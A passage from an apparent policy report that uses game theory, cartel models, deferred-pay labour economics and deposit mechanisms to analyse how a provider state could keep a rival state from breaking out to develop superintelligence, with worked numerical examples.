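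Each step of the argument moves the end of the agreement earlier. If both governments follow the argument back to the start, they never sign, even though both might have preferred 27 years of restraint to none.

Whether this happens depends on what the provider is paying for. The benefit in the final year is about 21. If a year's delay is worth 30 to the provider, it should keep paying until the exit, and foreseeing that exit doesn't weaken the agreement in earlier years. The danger is greater if the provider pays mainly in the hope of permanent restraint, because a few more years of benefits then look like wasted money.

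An agreement is also more likely to unravel if acting first brings a large advantage, as it well might if a breakout took only months. Both governments could then become nervous long before the benefits had become too small.

The provider can only guess at D, so it won't know whether the recipient means to leave in year 20 or year 40. The argument then has no definite last year to start from, and this doubt may keep an imperfect agreement going for some time. That stability is fragile, because better intelligence about the recipient's plans could destroy it.

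### If the chance to break out might disappear

So far the recipient has been able to wait without risking its chance to break out. In reality, another state might build superintelligence first, or the provider's defences might improve so much that a late breakout would fail. Suppose the recipient has a yearly chance λ of permanently losing the option to break out, and that the provider then stops paying because it no longer faces that threat.

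The chance that the option is still open after t years is e^(−λt). Both the benefit due in year t and a breakout planned for that year depend on this chance, so the recipient marks each of them down by

e^(−rt)·e^(−λt) = e^(−(r+λ)t).

In every formula above, r becomes r + λ. The benefit that just matches a payoff growing at g is now

b(t) = (r + λ − g)·D(t).

With r = 5%, g = 3% and λ = 2%, the first payment rises from 2 to 4. Likewise, McDonald and Siegel found that a chance of a project suddenly becoming worthless changes investors' decisions in the same way as a higher interest rate.

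The risk also brings the planned exit forward, from year 27.5 to year 7.2 in the lagging example with a λ of 5%. Staying for ever is then worth only 92 at signing, so the agreement fails the test for permanent restraint from the first day.

The effect is even stronger when D grows quickly. A recipient with r = 5% and a payoff growing by 10% a year is happy to wait if its opportunity is safe. If it sees a 10% chance each year of losing that opportunity, its combined rate is 15%, and it has no reason to wait without benefits. The provider must supply benefits of 5 a year from the start, and more each year after that. The whole package is worth 100 instead of 165 because the provider may never have to supply the later benefits, but it can no longer go ten years before supplying any.

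The recipient's incentive to break out now therefore depends heavily on whether it believes it could still do so later. It has a strong reason to act now if it expects the provider to pull permanently ahead, but it can wait if the provider has also stopped. So a joint halt may require smaller benefits to keep the recipient in the agreement during the early years than an agreement that lets the provider continue developing AI, even if D is the same in both.

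The provider could also promise to keep paying after the option closes. With D constant at 100 and r and λ both at 5%, the recipient needs 10 a year if payments would stop when the option closes, but only 5 if they would continue forever. The lower figure is enough if the recipient believes the provider would keep its promise once it no longer feared a breakout.

The payoff could also jump. Suppose D is 100, r is 5%, and each year there is a 5% chance that a breakthrough raises D to 272 for good. The provider could pay nothing before the breakthrough and 13.6 a year after it. Before the jump, that promise is worth 136, which is more than the 100 the recipient would get from breakout. If the benefit can't change when D does, the provider has to pay 13.6 a year from the start, and those payments are worth twice as much as the promise. The promised increase deters the recipient less when the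 breakthrough is less likely, so with a yearly chance of 1%, the provider would also need to pay about 3.3 a year before the breakthrough.

A benefit that rises after a breakthrough lets the provider give less, but both governments have to agree that a breakthrough has happened. The recipient would gain by announcing a breakthrough that had changed nothing. It might also learn of a real breakthrough first and leave the agreement before the provider could respond.

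### What cartels do when their markets change

Cartels have to be self-enforcing too, because a firm can't be sued for breaking a secret agreement to keep prices high. The firm's gain from undercutting the others corresponds to D, and the future profits it would lose in a price war correspond to V.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study a cartel whose market rises and falls. In the simplest version of their model, N identical firms share the market and each earns a profit of Π at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price very slightly takes all the customers and earns about NΠ, a gain of (N − 1)Π. The others then sell at cost for ever, so the cheater loses all its future cartel profits, worth K. The monopoly price lasts only while

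(N − 1)·Π ≤ K.

A boom raises Π but not K, because demand in this model varies at random and a good year doesn't help predict the next one. When demand is high enough, the cartel has to lower its price to reduce the gain from cheating.

Suppose two firms normally earn 10 a year each, and a cheater would lose future profits worth 15. In an ordinary year, a firm would gain only 10 by undercutting the other, so it isn't worthwhile. In a rare boom, each firm could earn 20 at the monopoly price, and a cheater would gain another 20. To prevent cheating, the cartel lowers its price until each firm earns only 15.

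According to Rotemberg and Saloner, the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s fits the theory. In an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they also say they were surprised that cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle, because the industry had a reputation for cartels that fell apart in recessions.

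A firm in a recovery usually expects next year to be better still, so random demand describes most business cycles poorly. Haltiwanger and Harrington's 1991 paper, *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, models firms that anticipate such changes. In their model, the gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because a price war would cost them less in future profits.

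Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains the result by comparing two moments with the same level of demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. The gain from cheating is the same at both, but a cheater loses more when demand is rising because the profits it gives up in the next few years are larger.

Steady growth helps a cartel for the same reason. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next year. Two equal firms can keep the monopoly price in an unchanging market if δ is at least 0.5. If the market grows at a rate g each year, the condition becomes

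δ·(1 + g) ≥ 0.5.

Firms with a δ of 0.48 can't cooperate in an unchanging market, but they can if it grows by 5% a year, because growth has the same effect as making the firms more patient. Growth also has this effect on a benefits-for-restraint bargain when b and D grow together, which is why the first payment could fall from 5 to 2.

If the benefit is fixed, the recipient is like a firm in a random boom, more tempted to cheat even though it would lose no more by cheating than before. The recipient's expectations also matter. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, found that a cartel's best prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and fall in booms if fast growth tends to give way to slow growth. Similarly, one large increase in benefits would do little to deter a recipient that expected the provider to reverse it.

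Growth in a market can also attract a new firm, and the prospect of its entry can undermine cooperation among existing firms before it arrives (Vasconcelos 2008, *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*). The profits from cooperating may not last, much as the recipient's benefits may not last when λ is high.

The results for cartels also depend on how much a price war hurts. Fabra finds that when firms have little spare capacity, cooperation is hardest while demand is rising. Rivals can't easily flood a booming market, so a firm has less reason to fear their retaliation. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose their own capacity and find that Haltiwanger and Harrington's price pattern reverses if capacity is expensive enough. The equivalent danger for an AI agreement is that a recipient gets better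 at withstanding sanctions as its permitted AI industry grows. D would then rise even if the prize stayed the same.

The comparison with cartels has limits. Rivals can punish a firm after it cheats, but other states may be unable to punish a state that has broken out successfully. A cartel can also reduce the temptation to cheat by lowering its price as soon as a boom begins. Governments probably cannot reduce D that quickly, so the provider has to rely mainly on the benefits it has promised for later.

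## Why do self-enforcing agreements pay late?

Employers face a smaller version of the provider's problem. A worker can take this month's wage and do little for it, and often the worst the employer can do is end the job, which hurts more if the best-paid years are still to come. In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear modeled this idea with firms that pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. Economists use the term backloading for placing the larger rewards late, so that there is always more to lose by leaving.

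In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz (1989) use the term "trust fund" for what a worker would lose if dismissed. The fund can be empty on the first day, because a worker who has just taken a job no better than the alternatives would lose nothing by being dismissed. A bond that the worker paid up front and forfeited for shirking would solve this. Late pay is an imperfect substitute, and Akerlof and Katz find that without a bond the best pay scheme often costs the firm more in total than the market rate. In an AI restraint agreement, the equivalent of the bond would be a deposit from the recipient, which the previous section ruled out.

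Pay can also rise for a reason unrelated to shirking. In *A Theory of Wage Dynamics* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1982), firms and workers gradually learn how productive each worker is. Wages never fall, and they rise only when a worker's market value overtakes the current wage. *Are Starting Wages Reduced by an Insurance Premium for Preventing Wage Decline?* (2015) explains that starting pay is low because it includes a deduction for insurance against later wage cuts. This model is closer to a bargain with a rising breakout payoff, since the employer has to respond to a better outside option. But unlike a worker, who can show an offer letter, a state has no document to prove what a breakout would be worth.

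### Ray's theorem

Debraj Ray found in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002) that late rewards are a feature of a very wide class of agreements. He studies a principal and an agent who deal with each other repeatedly, such as an employer and a worker. In this report, the employer corresponds to the provider, the worker to the recipient, and hours of work to units of restraint.

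The two sides differ in what they can commit to. The provider can end the relationship at the start of any period, but once it agrees to that period's terms, it has to deliver. The recipient can take the benefit and then break its side of the deal.

In period t the recipient supplies restraint h(t), which is worth h(t) to the provider and costs the recipient e(h(t)). It receives a benefit w(t). Both sides use the discount factor δ, the value today of 1 received next period. If the recipient cheats, it keeps the current benefit and gets v in every later period. It therefore complies only if

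[w(t) − e(h(t))] + δ[w(t+1) − e(h(t+1))] + δ²[w(t+2) − e(h(t+2))] + … ≥ w(t) + δv/(1 − δ).

This is the no-deviation constraint, and it has the same form as V(t) ≥ D(t). The provider has a participation constraint, which says that it must never expect a loss from carrying on:

[h(t) − w(t)] + δ[h(t+1) − w(t+1)] + δ²[h(t+2) − w(t+2)] + … ≥ 0.

An agreement is self-enforcing if both constraints hold at every date. It is efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Ray proved that after a finite number of periods, every efficient agreement turns into the one that is best for the party that can renege, here the recipient, however much the initial terms favor the provider.

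If the first benefit has no lower limit, the change is complete by the second period. Ray's argument for this special case has five steps.

1. Restraint starts below the efficient level, because the temptation to cheat limits how much the recipient can credibly promise. One more unit of restraint is therefore worth more to the provider than it costs the recipient.
2. Suppose that the terms from the second period onwards are not the best possible for the recipient. Then the provider must still expect to gain from those later periods.
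3. The provider can therefore promise a little more in the second period and still want to continue.
4. The bigger promise gives the recipient more to lose in the first period, so it can credibly offer more restraint then. The extra restraint is valuable enough to repay the provider for the promise and leave the recipient better off as well.
5. Both sides have gained, so the original agreement was not efficient after all. An efficient agreement must already give the recipient its best terms from the second period onwards.

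A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. All numerical examples of Ray's model here are this report's own calculations, and they set the cost of restraint h at h²/2 and δ at 0.6. Suppose restraint is 0.7, which costs the recipient 0.245. The provider promises an extra 0.10 next period, worth 0.06 today. The recipient can now credibly bear a cost of 0.245 + 0.06 = 0.305, which corresponds to restraint of 0.78. The provider gains 0.08 of restraint for a promise worth 0.06, and the two sides can share the difference.

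They can repeat this until the provider has no future gain left to give away. It then breaks even from that point on.

### The initial phase and the mature phase

The first benefit in that argument may have to be very low, or even a payment from the recipient to the provider. Many recipients could not accept that, so Ray also considers agreements that cannot leave the recipient with a net loss in any period. The recipient still ends up with its best terms, but later.

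Ray calls the years before that point the initial phase. For nearly all of this phase, the recipient gets as little as the limit allows, while the value of the benefits it can still expect rises. In the mature phase that follows, the terms are constant and don't depend on which side had more bargaining power at signing.

The next table shows the best agreement for a provider with all the bargaining power. The recipient has an outside option v of 0.25 and would also get 0.25 a period if it never signed.

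| Period | Restraint | Benefit | Recipient's net gain | Provider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.667 | 0.310 | 0.178 |
| 3 onwards | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.488 | 0 |

The provider takes its whole profit, worth 0.564 at signing, in the first two periods. If it had to offer the same terms in every period, its best option would be a benefit of 0.55 for restraint of 0.6, and its profit would be worth only 0.125. Delaying the benefits therefore gets the provider more restraint and more profit. Ray shows that in agreements with a longer initial phase, the provider's gain per period rises for most of that phase before dropping to zero.

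If the recipient has all the bargaining power, benefits are not backloaded. The agreement starts with the terms in the table's last row and never changes. The recipient still complies because of future benefits, but those are no larger than today's. In this model, benefits start low and rise later because the provider has some bargaining power and uses it to take its share early. A strong recipient such as China might well insist on the full benefit from the first year, and the agreement would be just as stable if the recipient's outside option were fixed.

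The theorem also assumes that temptation limits the agreement. If v were below about 0.167 in this example, the recipient could credibly offer full restraint, h = 1, on its own best terms. Beyond that point, the recipient would lose more from further restraint than the provider would gain. A small shift of bargaining power towards the provider would then lower the benefit in every period, and the benefit would not need to rise later.

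### How a better outside option reduces restraint

In the mature phase the benefit equals the restraint, and the most restraint that the recipient can credibly offer is the largest h for which

δh − h²/2 ≥ δv.

Solving this gives h = δ + √(δ² − 2δv), as long as h is no more than 1. The results for δ = 0.6 are as follows.

| Outside option per period, v | Sustainable restraint | Recipient's net gain per period |
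|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.946 | 0.499 |
| 0.25 | 0.845 | 0.488 |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.420 |
| Above 0.30 | No agreement | – |

Sustainable restraint falls slowly at first, then faster, until no agreement can be sustained. Less restraint is worth less to the provider, so the provider will offer only a smaller benefit, and the recipient then has less to lose by breaking the agreement. Above 0.30, no amount of restraint is worth enough to the provider to justify the benefit needed to sustain it.

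The recipient's net gain of 0.420 in the third row is well above its outside option of 0.30, yet the agreement only just holds. This is because the recipient could stop restraining itself and still collect one more benefit of 0.6 before falling back to 0.30 a period. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive because the recipient collects less before the benefits stop. In the model, faster detection means shorter periods and so a higher δ.

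The table compares recipients whose outside options are fixed at different levels. It doesn't show what happens when one recipient's option rises from 0.20 to 0.30, because that recipient would expect the rise and might leave, or demand more, long before the option reached 0.30.

A discount factor of 0.6 is also low. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it corresponds to a period of about ten years, so the example suits a very impatient recipient or one that could cheat unnoticed for a long time. If δ is 0.95, the recipient can offer full restraint at any outside option up to about 0.474, and no agreement exists above 0.475. Agreements with a patient recipient therefore rarely involve partial restraint, and a provider that expected restraint to weaken gradually before an agreement failed might get no warning.

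### When cooperation itself raises the temptation

The outside option v in the employment example stays the same however much the two sides cooperate. Ray's general model allows the gain from cheating to depend on the current terms, as it does when a borrower can run off with a larger loan. Foreign investment has this problem too. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, study a company that invests in a country whose government can seize everything the investment produces. The company can respond only by never investing there again. The government holds back if

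payment now + α × (value of later payments) ≥ output it could seize,

where α is the discount factor. More investment means more output, so each increase in cooperation also raises the right-hand side.

The company's best plan is to invest little and pay the government nothing at first. As the promised payments come closer, it can safely invest more. Investment may stop rising for a time, but it never falls. According to the abstract of the published version, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), investment reaches the efficient level only in some cases, while the company's expected future returns decline.

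Thomas and Worrall work through an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. A bad year produces nothing, and a good year produces 4√I, where I is investment. The efficient level of I is 1. If α is 7/8 and the company has all the bargaining power, their formulas give investment of 0.26 at the start, 0.43 after one good year, 0.70 after two and 1 after three. The output the government could seize in a good year doubles from 2 to 4 as investment rises. The government receives nothing in the first two good years and about 0.25 in the third. To invest 1 from the beginning, the company would have had to promise payments worth about 3.6 at signing instead of 1.8.

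A provider of chips or AI systems would be in a similar position, because the recipient could use them for frontier development. The model suggests making the first deliveries small and increasing them only as the recipient has more to lose. The simplest version of the model does not account for chips continuing to work for years after a seizure. But Thomas and Worrall also consider a government that keeps the company's capital after expropriating it, and investment still rises in steps.

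Imperial Oil, for example, split its investment into six stages when it resumed a large tar sands project in Canada in the 1980s. An executive explained that the company wanted the incentives to remain in place. The United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963, under the Hickenlooper Amendment, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of American oil companies. Having already lost the aid, Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. A provider that cuts off everything after a first violation would have nothing left to withhold after a second.

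The threat in this model, that the company never invests again after a seizure, is also harsher than most real ones. Carrying it out would hurt the company too, so both sides would want to reconcile. Thomas and Worrall find that allowing for this preserves the pattern but makes cooperation harder. In a simple case without bad years, efficient investment requires a discount factor of about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

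Unlike seized output, which is a one-time gain, knowledge stays with the recipient. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) studies an expert who trains a novice. The novice has no money and can leave at any time, so each lesson permanently improves the novice's outside option. The expert could teach everything on the first day, but a fully trained novice would have no reason to pay.

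The expert therefore teaches slowly. The working-paper version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) derives the best pace for the expert, which is simple in continuous time. Suppose full knowledge is worth 100, training has n years left, and the discount rate is r. A novice who earns nothing until the end values staying at 100·e^(−rn), so the knowledge already taught can be worth no more than that, or the novice would leave. As n shrinks, the value of the knowledge taught can grow at the rate r.

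The expert also has to choose N, the total length of training. A longer training period gives the expert more years of the novice's work, but it has to begin with less knowledge, so each year's work is worth less. The expert's profit is proportional to

N·e^(−rN),

which is greatest when N = 1/r. The first lesson is free and gives the novice 1/e, or about 37%, of full productivity. At a discount rate of 5% the training takes about 20 years, and at 10% it takes about ten. More patient people therefore end up with a slower and more wasteful apprenticeship.

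The novice's outside option grows at exactly r until training ends, and the novice keeps nothing in the meantime. This matches the previous section's formula, b = (r − g)·D, which gives a benefit of zero when g equals r. But the expert sets g here, whereas nobody controls the outside option in Ray's employment example. In the AI case, the provider would control only the part that comes from its own transfers, because progress elsewhere would keep raising the recipient's outside option even if the provider transferred nothing.

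Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI. In the first, the novice will become a competitor, so the expert teaches even more slowly. A provider of frontier AI would have the same worry. In the second, the knowledge is worth less without something the expert controls, such as a factory or a trademark. Training is then shorter, and the expert can go on charging a fee after it ends. Without such an asset, the expert has nothing to withhold after the last lesson. That makes the arrangement a poor way to secure permanent restraint, since the recipient would finish with everything it needed to break out.

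Late lessons also lose their value if the novice can learn the same things elsewhere. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo warn that AI now performs more of the menial work that juniors offer in exchange for their training. According to Kellogg Insight (2026), Rayo describes a race between two effects of AI, one that shrinks the profit from an apprenticeship and one that increases it. A provider that promised to deliver today's best models in three years would have a worse problem, because the recipient could probably download something better by then.

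### Recipients that cannot wait

In the simplest models, delay makes neither side worse off, because both discount at the same rate and neither minds when it is paid. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, note that backloading becomes less attractive if the party that can't commit is also less patient. Suppose the provider discounts at 5% and the recipient at 10%. A benefit of 100 in ten years costs the provider 61 in today's terms, but the recipient values it at only 37. The recipient would prefer 61 now, but a benefit it has already received gives it no reason to stay. Ray points out that impatience favors paying early while the need to keep the recipient in the agreement favors paying late, and leaves open which consideration is stronger.

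In the earlier example, with an outside option of 0.25, reducing δ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers sustainable restraint from 0.845 to 0.5. No agreement exists if δ is below 0.5.

Short-lived governments are an extreme case. A leader who discounts at 5%, has a 20% yearly chance of losing office and cares only about benefits received while in office would value a benefit of 100 in ten years at about 6.5 today. But breakout also takes time, and if a frontier AI programme needs five years to succeed, the same leader has little reason to start one. The agreement is most at risk when a breakout would bring gains quickly but the benefits of restraint would come slowly, and faster AI progress makes that combination more likely.

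Some recipients need help at once. A poor country may value electricity or medicine this year far more than a larger amount later, and Ray's initial phase would give it almost nothing for as long as it would accept that. When Thomas and Worrall's 1990 model allows for a government that dislikes uneven income, the company may have to pay it something from the start. Their result that investment grows over time holds only if this dislike is not too strong.

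Borrowing against the late benefits would let the recipient spend them early, but it would also remove most of their deterrent effect. If the recipient then broke out, the lender would lose the benefits and the recipient would lose only its access to credit. Ray's model excludes this by assuming that the agent can't borrow against future earnings. A provider would have to exclude it in the text of the agreement, perhaps by supplying services that the recipient can't sell or pledge as collateral.

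The recipient must also believe the late benefits will arrive. *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts* (2011), an experimental test of Lazear's model, treats the employer's commitment as a separate condition, predicting that workers will respond to deferred pay if firms can bind themselves to it in advance. A recipient that sees a 70% chance of delivery will value a promise of 100 at 70. The provider could promise 143 to compensate, but a larger promise would be harder to keep, so the recipient might reasonably doubt it more.

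Ray's result gives the party that is paid late good reason to doubt that the provider will keep paying. By the mature phase, the provider has already taken its profit and gains no more from continuing than from walking away.

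## Will the provider pay when the late benefits fall due?

In the earlier example, the recipient's breakout payoff grows from 100 to 272 over ten years and then stays there. The smallest stream of benefits that keeps the recipient in the agreement provides nothing for ten years and 13.6 a year after that. When the first payment falls due, the provider is tempted not to pay, because it has already had ten years of restraint that the recipient can't take back.

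Ray raises the same doubt about the employer in his model, who is bound only to the current period's terms. Once the mature phase begins, the employer would do better to replace the senior worker with a junior one on low pay. Ray concedes that if the employer could do this at no cost, every efficient agreement would have the same terms in every period, and late rewards would disappear.

They reappear if replacing a worker is expensive, or if other workers can see how the employer treated the last one and punish the employer for it. A provider that needs China's restraint can't get it from another country, so the first condition probably holds. Reputation may matter less, because a provider that only ever makes one or two such bargains has few later recipients to impress.

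The provider could also stay in the agreement and demand better terms. Late rewards depend on the two sides not renegotiating each period with the bargaining power they had at signing, and a provider strong enough to negotiate low early benefits may also be strong enough to refuse to pay high ones later. Ray conjectures that in a larger group the late rewards go to the members who can renege. If the provider can renege too, that argument gives no reason to expect the recipient to end up with everything.

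### The joint value must cover both temptations

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, let both sides break their word. A worker chooses how hard to work, and no court can verify the choice. The firm sees it and decides whether to pay a bonus, B. Let c be the cost of the effort to the worker, and let U and P be what the worker and the firm gain, in today's terms, if the job continues. The worker makes the effort if

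B + U ≥ c,

and the firm pays the bonus if

P ≥ B.

Adding the two conditions cancels the bonus and leaves U + P ≥ c, which means the two sides' combined future gains must be at least as large as the temptation.

Suppose the effort costs the worker 10, and continuing the job is worth 7 to the worker and 5 to the firm. Any bonus between 3 and 5 then works. If continuing is worth only 5 to the worker and 4 to the firm, the worker needs a bonus of at least 5 but the firm will pay at most 4, so the job can't last. Dividing the total of 9 differently wouldn't help, because it is less than the 10 that the effort costs.

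MacLeod and Malcomson prove that the condition is also sufficient if both sides are willing to start. If the total gain is large enough, the two sides can divide it in any way by choosing a suitable form of pay. The outside options may follow any path over time, so the result also covers a rising breakout payoff. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) extends this kind of analysis to workers with hidden information and again finds that self-enforcement limits the pay a firm can promise.

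The equivalent condition for a restraint agreement takes two steps. Let J(t) be the joint value at date t of continuing the agreement, and let E(t) be the provider's outside option. Assume that both states discount at the same rate and that a benefit costs the provider what it is worth to the recipient. The recipient then gets V(t) by continuing and the provider gets J(t) − V(t). The recipient stays if V(t) ≥ D(t), and the provider stays if J(t) − V(t) ≥ E(t). The promised value must therefore satisfy

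D(t) ≤ V(t) ≤ J(t) − E(t),

and such a value exists only if

J(t) ≥ D(t) + E(t).

An agreement that only just meets this condition at signing will fail unless J then grows at least as much as D and E together.

The condition is hard to meet because breakout is partly a contest for power. If a breakout only moved 272 from the provider to the recipient, preventing it would be worth exactly 272 to the provider, and the two states would have nothing to gain by agreeing. They can both gain only if a breakout would destroy something of value, for example through an expensive race or an AI catastrophe. If the provider's defences would reduce the damage from a breakout, the provider might lose less than the recipient gained, and no benefit would then satisfy both.

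E can also rise, because under a joint halt the provider can break out too, and cheaper chips and better methods raise its payoff from doing so. If both states' breakout payoffs start at 100 and grow by 10% a year for ten years, J must be at least 200 at signing and 544 in year ten.

The recipient may not know E. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses an employer-like party that knows its outside option while the other side doesn't. If that party has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its outside option so that its promises look credible, and then break them. Likewise, a provider that was quietly building strong defences would have reason to keep appearing to depend on the agreement.

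### The bill in year ten

The next table applies the condition to the ten-year example. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own unless a source is named. They measure the value of restraint relative to the provider's outside option, so E is zero. The provider values restraint at 12 a year, so permanent restraint is worth 240 to it at a 5% discount rate.

| | At signing | In year ten |
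|---|---|---|
| Recipient's breakout payoff | 100 | 272 |
| Benefits still to come | 165 | 272 |
| Restraint still to come, as valued by the provider | 240 | 240 |
| Provider's gain from continuing | 75 | −32 |

The agreement looks good at signing. But in year ten, the provider gains 32 by refusing to pay, even though it knows the recipient will then break out. To keep paying, it would have to value continued restraint at at least 272, or 13.6 a year.

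A provider that passes the test in year ten also passes it at signing, because the 272 is worth 165 at signing and the provider also gains the first ten years of restraint. In this example, the parties should check the provider's incentive at the date when the payments begin. Signing could still be politically awkward, because the provider has to promise benefits worth 165 to a state that could get only 100 by breaking out that day.

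A default may hurt the recipient less than expected. If the payments stop in year twelve and the recipient can still break out, it gets its breakout payoff of 272 then, and the earlier payments have compensated it for waiting. The same holds at every other date, because the cheapest stream of payments never leaves the recipient worse off for having waited. A recipient that distrusts the provider therefore doesn't need extra benefits, as long as it can still break out after a default.

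The provider may, however, choose when to stop paying. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that it strengthens its defences, cuts D from 272 to 150 and stops paying. The recipient would lose 122, so it needs another 6.1 a year to accept the risk, which brings the annual total to 19.7. A recipient that had let its AI engineers move into other work would face much the same problem.

### Deposits

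A deposit gives a state something extra to lose, but it matters who holds the money. In the employment example where continuing was worth only 9, suppose the worker posts a bond of 2 that the firm keeps if the job ends. The worker now needs a bonus of only 3, but the firm gains 2 by ending the job, so it will pay a bonus of at most 2. MacLeod and Malcomson show that in their model a bond always adds as much to the firm's temptation as it takes from the worker's. Courts in the model can't tell who caused the separation, so they can't stop the firm from dismissing a good worker and keeping the bond.

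Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, give the money to a neutral intermediary instead. Their mechanism works as follows.

1. In each period, every player chooses an action, and everyone sees what the others did.
2. Each player then decides whether to pay a deposit.
3. After the last period, the intermediary refunds the deposits. The first player to break the agreement gets nothing, and the others get back no more than they paid in.

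The deposit scheme is designed for agreements with a known last period, where cooperation normally unravels from the end. Suppose two players meet twice. Each earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 1. A payoff in the second round is worth 0.9 as much as one in the first. Without deposits, both cheat in round two, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round one. If each deposits 0.4 after round one, cheating in round two gains 0.4 and forfeits 0.4, which is just enough to deter it. Cheating in round one earns 1, while cooperating throughout is worth 1.1, after subtracting the 0.04 each player loses by waiting to get the deposit back.

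The main theorem of Salizzoni and colleagues covers any pattern of behaviour that players could sustain in an endless game, with some margin to spare, by threatening to stop cooperating. For every finite game that is long enough, some deposit scheme makes that pattern an equilibrium that no player can gain by departing from at any point. The proof compares what the deposits cost in today's terms with the stake the intermediary holds. A deposit of d per period never costs more than d/(1 − δ), however long the game lasts, but the stake keeps growing. If δ is 0.95 and the deposit is 1, the cost never exceeds 20, while the stake reaches 100 after a hundred periods.

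Earlier sections ruled out deposits because few governments would pay to give up frontier AI. With deposits, the joint condition becomes

J(t) + S(t) ≥ D(t) + E(t),

where S(t) is the total that the two states would lose by defaulting and that neither can reach. Suppose the recipient deposits 65 at signing and the money earns 5% a year. (The deposits in *Refundable Deposits* earn nothing, which makes them more costly.) By year ten the stake is worth 107, so benefits worth 165 are enough to match a payoff of 272. From then on the recipient gets 8.2 a year from the provider and 5.4 in interest on its own money. The promise at signing is worth 100 instead of 165, which closes the gap with the recipient's temptation on that day. A provider that values restraint at 240 would now keep paying.

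The recipient would accept this only if it couldn't do better by refusing to sign. If it could wait and break out in year ten without signing, it would have 165. The deposit suits a case where the halt itself creates the later temptation to break out, for instance by freezing a frontier that would otherwise have moved out of the recipient's reach.

It would be simpler for the provider to make the deposit. It needs a stake of 32 in year ten, which requires a deposit of about 19 at signing, and it expects to gain 75 from the agreement. The recipient's full benefits would then be credible, and the recipient would not have to hand over any money.

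The theorem requires a known upper limit on the gain from cheating. If D grew for twenty years instead of ten, it would reach 739, and a provider that still valued restraint at 240 would need a stake of about 500. The theorem also requires the intermediary to see what every player does, which is hard when a state might break out in secret. Salizzoni and colleagues leave imperfect monitoring to later work.

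They also admit that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". The players no longer have to bind themselves, but the intermediary has to honour the refund rule and stay solvent. For climate or trade agreements, they suggest government bonds as collateral. The provider's own bonds would be a poor choice, because they too depend on the provider keeping its word.

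AI could also make financial guarantees less effective. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their "power shift" problem is that if AI makes an economy grow enormously, sums that look very large today may look trivial later. They class escrow, in which a third party holds assets until a condition is met, as speculative. A deposit of a few hundred billion dollars might well restrain a government now but mean little to one that expected to dominate the world economy. Such a government might even be able to take the money back by force.

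### Other ways to make the promise credible

The provider could put the benefits in trust in advance, so that payment would not need the agreement of a later government. A trustee that received 165 at signing and earned 5% a year would have 272 in year ten and could then pay 13.6 a year indefinitely. This would be especially useful for an agreement with an end date, because the provider would already have received all the restraint when the final payment fell due. The ten-year agreement in the earlier example needed a payment of about 172 on completion, which 104 put in trust at signing would cover.

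The trustee still has to judge whether the recipient complied, and it would need protection from both states. The provider's legislature would also have to set aside the whole 165 at the start, ten years before the recipient received anything. A trust works for money but not for chips or AI models, which would be obsolete by the time the trustee released them.

Several providers could share the payments, so that an election in one country couldn't end all the benefits. But each provider gains from the recipient's restraint whether it pays or not. Suppose that in year ten the recipient would stay for benefits worth 272, and five providers each value its continued restraint at 80. If each promises 68, the total is 340, so any one of them could stop paying, save 68 and still enjoy the restraint. If each promises only 54.4, the total is exactly 272, and a single default would make the recipient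 leave, so each has good reason to pay. The surplus that protects the recipient against one default therefore encourages the providers to default. Deposits could help, because the mechanism of Salizzoni and colleagues works for any number of players and takes the stake only from the first to cheat.

Legislation also makes default harder, because a new government would have to repeal a law that funds the benefits for many years, which takes more than leaving an item out of the budget. The next legislature can still repeal the law, and a change of government can undo a commitment quickly, as happened when the US withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, in which a promise may show what today's leaders want, but both the leaders and their aims can change. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise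 to an adversary, especially if the country appeared to gain. In the example, the political damage from repeal would have to equal at least 32 to deter the provider.

Smaller, more frequent payments require no outside institution. MacLeod and Malcomson point out that a firm needs no legal obligation to pay if, whenever a payment falls due, it does better by paying and continuing than by stopping. A provider that paid 3.4 every quarter would never owe much at once, and the recipient would notice a default within months.

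A record of payment may build trust too. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, describe lenders who give a new client a small "testing loan" before risking more. They also cite evidence that when political violence forced Kenyan rose exporters to cut promised deliveries, the exporters cut less for older clients, with whom they had more reputation at stake. But the exporters wanted to keep selling roses, while a provider that plans to stop paying in year ten has every reason to pay on time until then.

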